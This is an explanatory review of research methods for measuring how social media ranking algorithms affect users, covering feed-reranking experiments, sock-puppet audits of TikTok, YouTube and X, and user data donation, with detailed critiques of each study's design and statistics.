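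The most serious limit is that the experiment ended about ten months before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since overhauled its published code and changed its weights. X could also have changed the ranker during the seven-week experiment without telling anyone. Even the direction of the effect may depend on the time and place. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranker promoted whatever engaged people, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. In another country it might push the other way. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off is more likely to last than the 0.12 estimate, since any ranker that introduces people to accounts they then follow could produce a similar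 one.

### Re-ranking posts in the browser

The two feeds on X differ in many ways, so Gauthier and colleagues couldn't tell which kind of post changed people's views. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's exposure to only one kind of post. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

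When a participant opened the For You feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A classifier picked out the political ones, and a language model checked each of those for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. If a post expressed at least four of them, the researchers counted it as hostile. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and the control groups had the same delay.

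The team ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the server pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The server could use only posts that X had sent, so it took the extra ones from other participants' feeds. Each experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline with no changes.

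| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The figures in brackets are confidence intervals, which are wide, and two come close to zero. But opposite treatments had opposite effects, which is reassuring. Sadness changed in the same direction as anger. The survey afterwards found no significant difference in either emotion, so those effects were probably short-lived. The researchers found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts, though the sample could have been too small to detect small changes.

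Participants probably didn't adjust their answers to please the researchers, because 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But they were an unusual group, because they used X on a computer, agreed to install software that could read their feeds, and had feeds with at least 5% political content. That last requirement excluded about a quarter of the people who passed the technical checks. The study also took place during a heated election campaign, and the researchers asked about lasting effects only on the day after the study ended.

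The experiment is good evidence that hostile political posts make people feel colder towards the other party. It doesn't show how much X's ranker adds to the problem, because it didn't compare the ranked feed with an unranked one. Piccardi and colleagues think engagement-based ranking probably amplifies hostile political posts, since political posts get more engagement than others. But in their data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones.

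### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same method for much longer. Its organisers held a competition for new ways to rank a feed, and a panel of academics judged the entries. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries, plus two rankings of their own choosing, on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans who used social media on a computer. Each ranking had between 1,300 and 1,450 users, and a larger control group kept the platforms' own feeds.

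| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
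| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the study had too few participants to establish which ranking is best.

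The polarisation result is statistically fragile. Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings had done nothing and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one outcome passing the usual 5% significance threshold. Changes in time on X and in people's reported experience passed a stricter 1% threshold, but the change in polarisation passed only the 5% one. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

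The sample also shrank. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, fewer than 10,000 kept it for a week. That early loss can't bias the comparison much, because the rankings didn't start until people had been in the study for at least two weeks. The later loss matters more. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the team had planned to keep as many as 12,000. The team found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings, but the kinds of people who stayed may still have differed.

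The language models and other classifiers that scored the posts raise a problem of construct validity. The team planned to include a classifier for nuance but removed it after finding that it mostly measured comment length. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Republican or Democrat would find valuable, and nobody systematically checked those predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

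Diverse Approval also changed during the experiment. Its designers raised the minimum share of political posts from 15% to 20% for nine days in October, widened the range of news sources, and later filtered out local politics. For more than two weeks, a bug stopped it from working on twitter.com, though it still worked on x.com. But the paper includes a dated log of all this, so readers know what the treatment was at any time. Meta didn't supply such a log for its emergency changes in 2020.

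The effects on time spent were small and mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that a company's own ranking doesn't always keep people on its platform longest. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted these rankings for everyone. There is strong reason to expect this, because the extension didn't change feeds on phones, so many participants still saw much of the ordinary feed. The paper also predicts that less polarised users would share less polarising posts and that creators would adapt to the new ranking. Those effects are forms of interference, so an experiment on individuals can't confirm them, even if it lasts six months.

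### Custom feeds on Bluesky

An extension can only use the posts a platform sends, whereas Bluesky gives researchers access to every public post. Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment in which 2,000 Bluesky users each got one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and was meant to give more to constructive posts.

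According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts after the election, so the 80% may refer to outrage. The team could be sure that the ranking caused the difference because it wrote the ranker and had a record of everything people posted, and studies of Facebook or X seldom have both.

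The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, as expected from a feed that demotes toxic posts. But it also showed less constructive content, the opposite of what its designers intended. One of the journal's referees asked them to explain this result.

Users of the engagement-based feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they were worse at judging how acceptable other people found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated others' tolerance of such posts, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to them. A quotation in Northwestern's release describes the opposite error, but the release also calls the direction of the error unexpected, which fits Kellogg's version better. The feeds didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone engaged with toxic content on any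 of the three feeds.

The journal also published its referees' comments, which show how the design changed. The first plan was to pay people to open anonymous Bluesky accounts. Referees objected that these people would have no friends there and little reason to stay, so the team recruited active Bluesky users instead. That made the experiment more realistic, but Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not hold for a more evenly divided network.

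The team also dropped partisan animosity as a main outcome because the planned sample was too small to detect effects of the size usual in this field. The final paper still reports that users of the chronological feed felt less animosity than users of the engagement-based one. One referee, however, noted that the team had excluded people who logged in too rarely or skipped too many surveys, apparently without having planned to, and that more people had dropped out of the chronological group. The referee thought the difference in dropout was probably too small to explain the results, but asked for further checks.

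### Which results really conflict

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Brady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | X | X | Facebook, Reddit, X | Bluesky |
| Participants | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 | 2,000 |
| Length | 7 weeks | 10 days | 6 months | 8 weeks |
| Comparison | X's ranked feed and its chronological feed | X's ranked feed with fewer or more hostile posts, and the same feed unchanged | Five new rankings and the platforms' own | Engagement-based, chronological and diversified feeds |
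| Feelings about the parties | No detectable change | Warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, cooler with more | Slightly smaller gap between the parties | Less animosity on the chronological feed than on the engagement-based one |

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello comments that Piccardi and colleagues' findings appear to contradict Meta's chronological-feed experiment, but the two experiments changed different things. Facebook's chronological feed was more civil but less trustworthy, so any effects on people's feelings could have cancelled out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts and little else. In the same article, Quattrociocchi similarly thinks that changing which side's posts people see often does little, while changing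 how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

This also explains how Gauthier and colleagues could find no change in affective polarisation on X even though Piccardi and colleagues found one. Switching between X's two feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism at once, but it may not change the amount of hostile content by nearly as much as the 91% in the browser experiment.

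The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect when the Meta experiments didn't, but the results are compatible. Meta's experiment on like-minded posts could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the Challenge's average effect was less than a quarter of that. An effect as small as the Challenge's could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020. The Challenge team says the most likely reason for the difference is that Meta tested different rankings, which may also be right.

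Similar-looking results can also measure different things. Stray and colleagues found a 1.5-point reduction in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party. They describe this as similar to the 2.1-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which was a change in warmth towards the other party alone. Part of the reduction in the gap came from people cooling towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

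The experiments' results seem to conflict on whether people like a less hostile feed. After the election, Bluesky users enjoyed the platform more with the diversified feed than with the engagement-based one, while participants in the Challenge reported slightly worse experiences overall. Most of that decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. The ranking most like the diversified feed moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up, and it didn't significantly worsen people's experience.

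One conflict is harder to explain by differences in treatment. Brady's team, Gauthier and colleagues and the Meta researchers all compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and asked how people felt about the other party, but only Brady's team found an effect. The effect may be real, since a custom ranker could be cruder than X's or Facebook's and promote more outrage. For now, though, the larger experiments deserve more weight, because animosity was a secondary outcome in the Bluesky experiment and its groups lost people at different rates.

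Researchers could settle this by repeating the Bluesky experiment, which, unlike the Meta studies, needs no company's permission. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) see the same advantage in browser re-ranking. Recruiting enough people would be difficult, though. An experiment with one survey at the end needs about 6,300 people on each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Weekly surveys and good baseline data would lower that number, but Brady's team had only 2,000 people across all three feeds.

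## Audits with automated accounts

Experiments on people need thousands of volunteers, and some groups, such as children or heavy viewers of extremist videos, are very hard to recruit. Researchers who only want to know what a platform shows different users don't need volunteers. They can run an audit study, in which they test a system from outside by varying its inputs and recording its outputs.

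Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers later sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Only the names differed, so they had to be the cause of any consistent difference in the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way and described five types of audit.

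| Type | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the algorithm | The system's behaviour also depends on its data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect it from them | No random assignment, and the sample may lack the people who matter |
| Scraping audit | Send a platform repeated queries | No random assignment, and the queries may not resemble real use |
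| Sock-puppet audit | Run automated accounts that imitate users | It puts false data into the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pay people, or find volunteers, to act as testers | Cost |

In 1984 US regulators made airline reservation systems disclose how they ranked flights, after American Airlines had used its own system to put its own flights first. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, even though reading the code seems the most direct approach. Programmers who could all read the same part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed in public about what it did.

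Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising, largely because platforms' terms, and possibly US law, prohibited automated accounts (sock puppets) but not paid testers. Auditors still face legal risk, but *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, reports that sock puppets have become one of the two main methods, alongside human participants. Researchers also use sock puppets to check whether the data that platforms provide for research match what users see.

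### How a sock-puppet audit works

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used a design that shows the usual steps.

1. They chose a question, such as whether watching some videos for longer changes what TikTok recommends.
2. They opened two new accounts with the same language and location.
3. They varied one thing. In one scenario, both accounts watched a quarter of each video, except that the test account watched 25 randomly chosen videos per session to the end.
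4. They ran both accounts at the same time, so that a big news story would affect both.
5. They repeated this over four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, to give the recommender time to react.
6. They measured how far the two feeds differed.
7. They also ran a control pair, in which both accounts behaved identically.

The control pair is necessary because two accounts that do the same things still get different videos. Recommenders make some choices at random, and a company may have put the two accounts into different internal tests.

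Suppose you want to know whether liking football videos changes a feed. You show each account 100 videos and count how many of them the other account didn't get. An account that likes football videos and one that likes nothing have 25 videos in common, so their feeds differ by 75%. Two accounts that both like nothing have 40 in common, so theirs differ by 60%. If $D$ is the difference within a pair, the effect of the likes is

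$$D_{\text{test}} - D_{\text{control}} = 75 - 60 = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Without the control pair, you might have attributed all 75 points to the likes.

One control pair and one test pair are not enough, because the noise varies from pair to pair. Suppose five control pairs differ by 50%, 56%, 60%, 64% and 70%. The average is still 60%, but a single test pair at 75% could be a chance result. If five test pairs averaged 75% and varied by the same amount, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. You would also have to count the football videos in each feed, since a larger difference doesn't show that the new videos are about football.

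### What the result describes

An audit like this identifies how the system responds to a scripted user, which helps separate the ranker's effects on a feed from the person's. A football fan's feed reflects years of the fan's own choices, whereas a new account has no history. Efstratiou and colleagues, who worked with real people's feeds, point out that automated accounts can therefore reveal what an algorithm does before user activity obscures it.

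An audit's result depends on how its automated accounts are scripted to behave. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used a program that learned by trial and error which actions made TikTok show more of a chosen subject. The program could get TikTok to serve twice as much negative content about mental health as a comparison account received. This is a good way to find out whether a feed can become harmful, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens to people, because they don't choose every like to get more of such content.

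Choosing a script also requires knowing something about the users. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews and observation in Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared that YouTube was teaching their children Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The team built accounts that searched and browsed as the children did, and research assistants labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get *fewer* Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. Results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, expecting French to take the place of Russian, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers couldn't interpret this result without knowing more about local concerns.

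Researchers need records from real users to find out what those users see, and experiments on people to find out how it affects them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment that used a modified version of YouTube's recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next one from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, and for others only two did. The paper reports limited effects on polarisation.

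### YouTube and the missing comparison

Many early audits examined whether YouTube leads people to extremist videos. They usually started from a chosen video and followed a chain of recommendations. YouTube's public interface made this easy, although Efstratiou and colleagues note that it no longer supports such studies. *Systematic review*, an overview of this research, criticises most of it for ignoring personalisation. Later audits gave each simulated user an account and a viewing history. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, for example, used 360 accounts in six political groups, from far left to far right.

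Even these audits lacked a comparison with what people would have watched without recommendations. Suppose an account follows YouTube's recommendations and 20% of the videos it watches are extreme. The recommender is moderating if the person the account imitates would have chosen 40% without it, and radicalising if they would have chosen 5%. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real people's viewing histories to try to supply this comparison.

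The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The team selected 125 sequences of 120 videos and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right content, who are rare in the population. For each sequence, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The others stopped following the person's choices:

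- one always took the top recommendation beside the current video
- one picked at random from the top 30 recommendations in that sidebar
- one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video a partisanship score, based on its channel, and calculated

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the score of the videos that the person chose and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score of those an account watched by following a rule. A positive result means that the person's choices were more partisan than the recommendations.

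On average they were, though the difference was small for people who watched centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. With ten more far-right videos among the first 60, the gap was 0.02 to 0.03 wider, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. An additional experiment with far-left histories had similar results.

The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those of a centrist user. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history further delayed the homepage's adjustment but made no difference to the sidebar.

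The calculation measures something weaker than preference, because the recommender had already influenced the real watch histories. Suppose YouTube always offers one far-right video among ten. An account that picks at random will watch 10% far-right videos, and a person who always picks the far-right one will watch 100%. The calculation counts the 90-point gap as the person's preference, but without recommendations that person might never have found most of the videos.

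The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not push passive viewers towards the far right. It doesn't show what the real viewers would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had to compress several months of viewing into two or three days, and they had no data from phones. Their result can't refute earlier claims about radicalisation, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and nobody outside the company can recreate the older system. YouTube says the changes cut watch time for harmful misinformation and borderline content by 50–70%.

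### Repeating the TikTok audits

Researchers can at least repeat an audit to see whether its findings still hold. Mosnar and colleagues did this for TikTok in January and February 2025. They mainly followed Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues. Boeker and Urman had run their audit more than three and a half years earlier.

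The work took about nine person-months. The code from one study was incomplete, and the link to the other study's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. TikTok had also changed: about one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the layout of its web pages changed several times during the audit. Boeker and Urman had set up some accounts to look for videos about a sports event that was long over by the time of the new audit. TikTok banned five of the new accounts before the audit ended, so some scenarios had less data than planned.

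The main finding, about which actions most affect recommendations, also changed. In the earlier studies, following a creator had the strongest effect, and watching a video for longer had about the same effect as liking it. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect and following a creator the second strongest, while liking had an effect only if the account consistently liked the same subjects. Vombatkere and colleagues' estimate that 30–50% of videos match a user's interests held up better. The new figure was about 36% for accounts with a fixed list of interests.

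These conclusions depend on how researchers measure the difference between feeds. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two of those, their similarity is 20%. The team calculated this for every possible pair of videos from the two feeds and took the average. That average can be low even when the feeds are the same. If both feeds contain the same two videos, one about cats and one about football, and those videos share no hashtags, only two of the four possible pairs match, so the average similarity is 50%.

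Mosnar and colleagues found an average similarity of only 10% between two accounts that behaved identically, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit. They interpret this as a sign that TikTok now recommends a wider range of videos. The size of the change is uncertain, because their paper also reports similarities of 25–38% for what appear to be the same kind of control accounts.

A looser measure counted two videos as fully similar if they shared a single hashtag, or if a hashtag from one formed part of a hashtag from the other, as "cat" does in "cutecat". Location appeared to matter much less by this measure. Similarity was around 65% between accounts in different countries and 80–90% between accounts within the United States, whereas by the strict measure accounts in different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as those within the United States.

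The team also measured how popular the videos were. As TikTok learns a user's interests, it tends to replace big hits with niche videos, so a larger fall in average view counts should mean stronger personalisation. The table compares the first 125 videos with the last 125, for accounts that acted on randomly chosen videos or creators.

| | Watching for longer | Liking or following |
|---|---|---|
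| Popularity, control account | −37.6% | −18.3% |
| Popularity, test account | −2.1% | −67.2% |
| Difference between the two | +35.5 points | −48.9 points |
| Hashtag similarity of test and control feeds | −2.1% | +9.1% for likes, +1.5% for follows |

On the popularity measure, likes and follows strongly personalised the feed, while longer watching had the opposite effect. On the hashtag measure, longer watching made the test account's feed less like the control's, and liking made the two more alike. A researcher using only one of these measures could have published either conclusion, depending on which measure they chose.

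The controls were also essential because, without them, the fall in popularity would have looked like strong personalisation. Popularity fell by 70% for accounts that watched videos on chosen subjects for longer, but it also fell by 64% for their controls, which had no chosen subjects.

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, but actions in the phone app appeared as expected. The recommender may never have received the likes and follows from the audit. If so, the test and control accounts looked the same to TikTok, and the gap of 48.9 points in the table is noise.

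This weakens the claim that watching has overtaken following, but there is better evidence that watching alone can change a feed. TikTok did record the watching, and the share of videos on the chosen subjects rose steadily, most of all for accounts that played each such video four times. The earlier studies had found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video. The system may have changed since then, but the method changed too. In the earlier studies, accounts sometimes watched a *smaller* part of each video they were supposed to like than of other videos.

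### Accounts driven by language models

A simple script can like any video with the hashtag "vaccine", but it can't distinguish videos that support vaccination from those that oppose it. Language models usually can, and since late 2024 several teams have used them to control sock puppets.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts. Each had an assigned subject and usually a side to take. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge from each video's title, description and transcript whether it fitted the account's assignment. If it did, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it moved on after a second or two.

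The accounts saw more than 80,000 different videos, too many to label by hand. One group first watched 25 videos on a contested subject, then spent up to an hour a day on the recommended feed for 15 days. The eight accounts that started with US politics saw 5,117 political videos. The eight that started with the flat-earth theory saw 735 videos about it, the vaccine accounts saw 126 about vaccines, and the climate change accounts saw six about climate change.

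Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. That is plausible, especially as hashtags about vaccines and about politics were similarly popular on the platform. But these accounts also had instructions to watch, like and bookmark any cooking video they encountered. Cooking is very popular on TikTok, so the accounts kept sending the recommender signals of interest in it. An account with the same contested interest but no instructions to engage with cooking videos would have been a useful control.

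Using one model both to steer the accounts and to score their feeds creates another problem. Suppose TikTok shows an account 100 vaccine videos and GPT-4.1 fails to recognise 20 of them. The researchers will count only 80, and the account will skip the other 20. TikTok's algorithm may treat the skips as a lack of interest and show fewer vaccine videos the next day. The model's errors would then look like suppression by the platform. Scoring the feeds with a different model, or having people check a sample of the skipped videos, would help to expose such errors.

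The team did test GPT-4.1 on 350 videos that they had labelled themselves. It identified the subject correctly in 95–98% of cases and the side in 90–100%. But these videos came from searches for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", and the team acknowledges that less obvious videos may be missing. The results also suggest that the test videos were unlike those in the feed. All the errors about subject were false alarms, at a rate of 2% for climate change. An average account saw roughly 1,200 different videos, so eight accounts should have produced nearly 200 of these false alarms, but they recorded only six climate videos in total. If the test overstated false alarms by that much, it is also a poor guide to how many real climate videos the model missed.

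*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the audit of X during the 2024 election, gave another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, more freedom. The model received a description of a person instead of a subject to look for. The description was drawn from census and survey data and included age, education and political outlook. The model then decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

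Automated accounts allowed an experiment that is impossible with real people. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old behave differently on X, so if their feeds differ, either their age or their behaviour could be the reason. The researchers created copies of the same imaginary person and changed only information available to X: the date of birth, a man's or woman's name, or the location of the internet connection. They kept the model's instructions the same so that each copy would react to posts like the original person.

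Averaged over all 14 imaginary people, these changes had no clear effect. Two of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, but neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. When each imaginary person was analysed separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects differed in direction. The researchers conclude that X responds to such traits in ways that depend on the rest of the profile. They treat the separate estimates as exploratory because each compares at most 20 accounts with 20 others.

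The audit's 826 accounts were copies of only 14 characters, eight on the left and six on the right. The researchers had planned 1,120 accounts, but the rest failed X's checks when the team created them. Adding copies makes the estimates for these characters more precise without making the characters more representative of Americans.

GPT-4o also didn't behave much like a person. It opened the replies to 57% of the posts it was shown, liked 6% and followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. Its instructions were to react at least once every five posts, but it processed each post separately, with no record of how many it had just skipped, and it reacted to about 63% of all posts. The time an account spent on a post also depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer, and X's ranking algorithm may count a longer stay as a sign of interest.

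The researchers argue that comparing copies of the same character cancels out the model's biases. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every copy's result. But suppose X shows more angry posts to accounts with an earlier date of birth, and GPT-4o opens the replies to angry posts more often than people do. X would then show those accounts even more angry posts, and the gap would grow. The estimated gap would be correct for a user who behaves like GPT-4o but could be too large for a human.

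The researchers accept that cancellation doesn't apply at all to the study's comparison of X's ranked feed with the Following feed. X also partly shaped the Following feed, the supposedly neutral baseline, because the model had chosen whom to follow from X's list of suggestions and added almost nobody later.

More realistic agents may reduce some of these errors. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes agents trained to predict, from a video's images and sound, what a particular kind of user would do. On the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, the variety of recommended videos fell as these agents kept watching. Better imitation makes the results more relevant to real users, but it also makes the audit harder to repeat. Another team would need the same model as well as the same instructions, and the model's owner may alter or withdraw it.

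Researchers can also keep the script and use language models only to label the videos. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27-week audit of this kind. Each account watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then spent six days on TikTok's recommended feed. Three models voted on the slant of each video. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that suited their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts were also more likely to see attacks on their own party (14.2%, against 5.8% for Republican accounts).

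Labelling errors couldn't influence what TikTok recommended here, because the models didn't control the accounts. But the models could judge only videos with an English transcript, which made up 26% of the recommendations. The plan of 21 accounts a week implied 567 runs, but only 323 succeeded. The videos' popularity didn't explain the skew, and Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't tell whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

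Pecher and colleagues found a tilt in the opposite direction in January 2026, when four accounts that showed equal interest in both sides of US politics received mostly left-leaning videos. Four accounts over ten days are much weaker evidence than 323 runs over half a year. Still, both results may be correct for their dates, since by 2026 people had a Republican president to criticise. To tell whether TikTok's ranker or what people were posting had changed, researchers would have had to run the same accounts, with the same instructions, throughout the 14 months in between.

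## Data that users donate

To find out what real people saw on a platform, rather than what it showed automated accounts, researchers can ask people for a copy of the records the platform keeps about them, a method called data donation. Researchers don't need the company's permission, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their own data. *Digital Trace Data Collection for Social Media Effects Research*, an overview of such methods, notes that California and Brazil have similar rules.

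### From a legal right to a dataset

In an early large data donation study, *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) recruited 347 TikTok users in January and February 2022. The users' files recorded 9.2 million video views.

1. The user requests the file in TikTok's settings and picks a format, either JSON, which programs can read easily, or ordinary text. TikTok takes a few days to prepare it.
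2. The user downloads the file and opens it in the researchers' tool.
3. The tool deletes private messages, profile details, IP addresses and similar information. This happens on the user's own device, before anything reaches the researchers.
4. The user reads what each remaining field contains and chooses which ones to give. Only the viewing history was compulsory. It earned $5, and most of the optional fields earned another $1 each.
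5. The user consents and uploads what is left.
6. The researchers look up every video on TikTok, because the file identifies each one only by its link.

Paying donors caused some trouble. The team found 31 files that people had submitted again under another email address, which would have cost $571. The advertisements were aimed at Americans, but 52% of the donors lived in Africa, probably because the money was worth more there.

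The same steps work for any service that lets people download their records, including AI chatbots. Researchers no longer have to write all the software themselves. *Me Among Us* (2026), a study of how to word requests for donations, cites two existing tools, Port and the Data Donation Module. Other researchers have invited participants to a research facility, where staff could help them with the download.

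### What the files contain

TikTok's file is unusually useful because its viewing history includes videos the user skipped, so it records exposure as well as engagement. It also lists likes, searches, shares, followed accounts and comments, but the comments appear without the videos they were posted on.

The viewing history recorded only when each video started, so Zannettou and colleagues had to infer how long people watched. If one video starts at 12:00:00 and the next at 12:00:20, the person probably watched the first for 20 seconds, but if the next starts an hour later, they probably put the phone down. The team treated any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break, so the last video before each break has no usable watch time.

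On platforms where people scroll through posts, the files usually record reactions but not the posts that people scrolled past. If a person sees 200 posts and likes four, the file may contain only those four, so a researcher can't tell what the other 196 were about. Some files do include viewed posts. *Data donation*, a web page for participants in one such study, explains that the tool extracts posts and advertisements they viewed, along with their likes and comments. Even detailed files can lack basic information, such as likes, which Zannettou and colleagues noted were missing from YouTube's.

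Companies also decide how far back the records go and how complete they are. All 347 TikTok files lacked two months of likes, and none contained any shares from before 28 July 2021. The viewing histories reached back as far as July 2020, but by the time of *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), TikTok supplied only the last 180 days. Zannettou and colleagues examined how people's use changed from the first day in their records. Repeating that analysis now requires finding people who joined TikTok within the past six months.

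### Recording the screen instead

If the file doesn't show what people saw, researchers can ask them to install software that records what appears on their screens. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) is the best-known example. Participants answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved the first page of results whenever they searched. The extension only recorded pages, unlike those that alter people's feeds. The team also recorded which results people opened and which websites they visited overall. The published version covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan ‘filter bubble’* (Stening, 2023).

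Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar news, but they differed more in what they opened. Differences in what people searched for, and in characteristics such as age, explained much of the small gap in their search results. Robertson and colleagues conclude that people read partisan news mainly because of their own choices, not Google's ranking.

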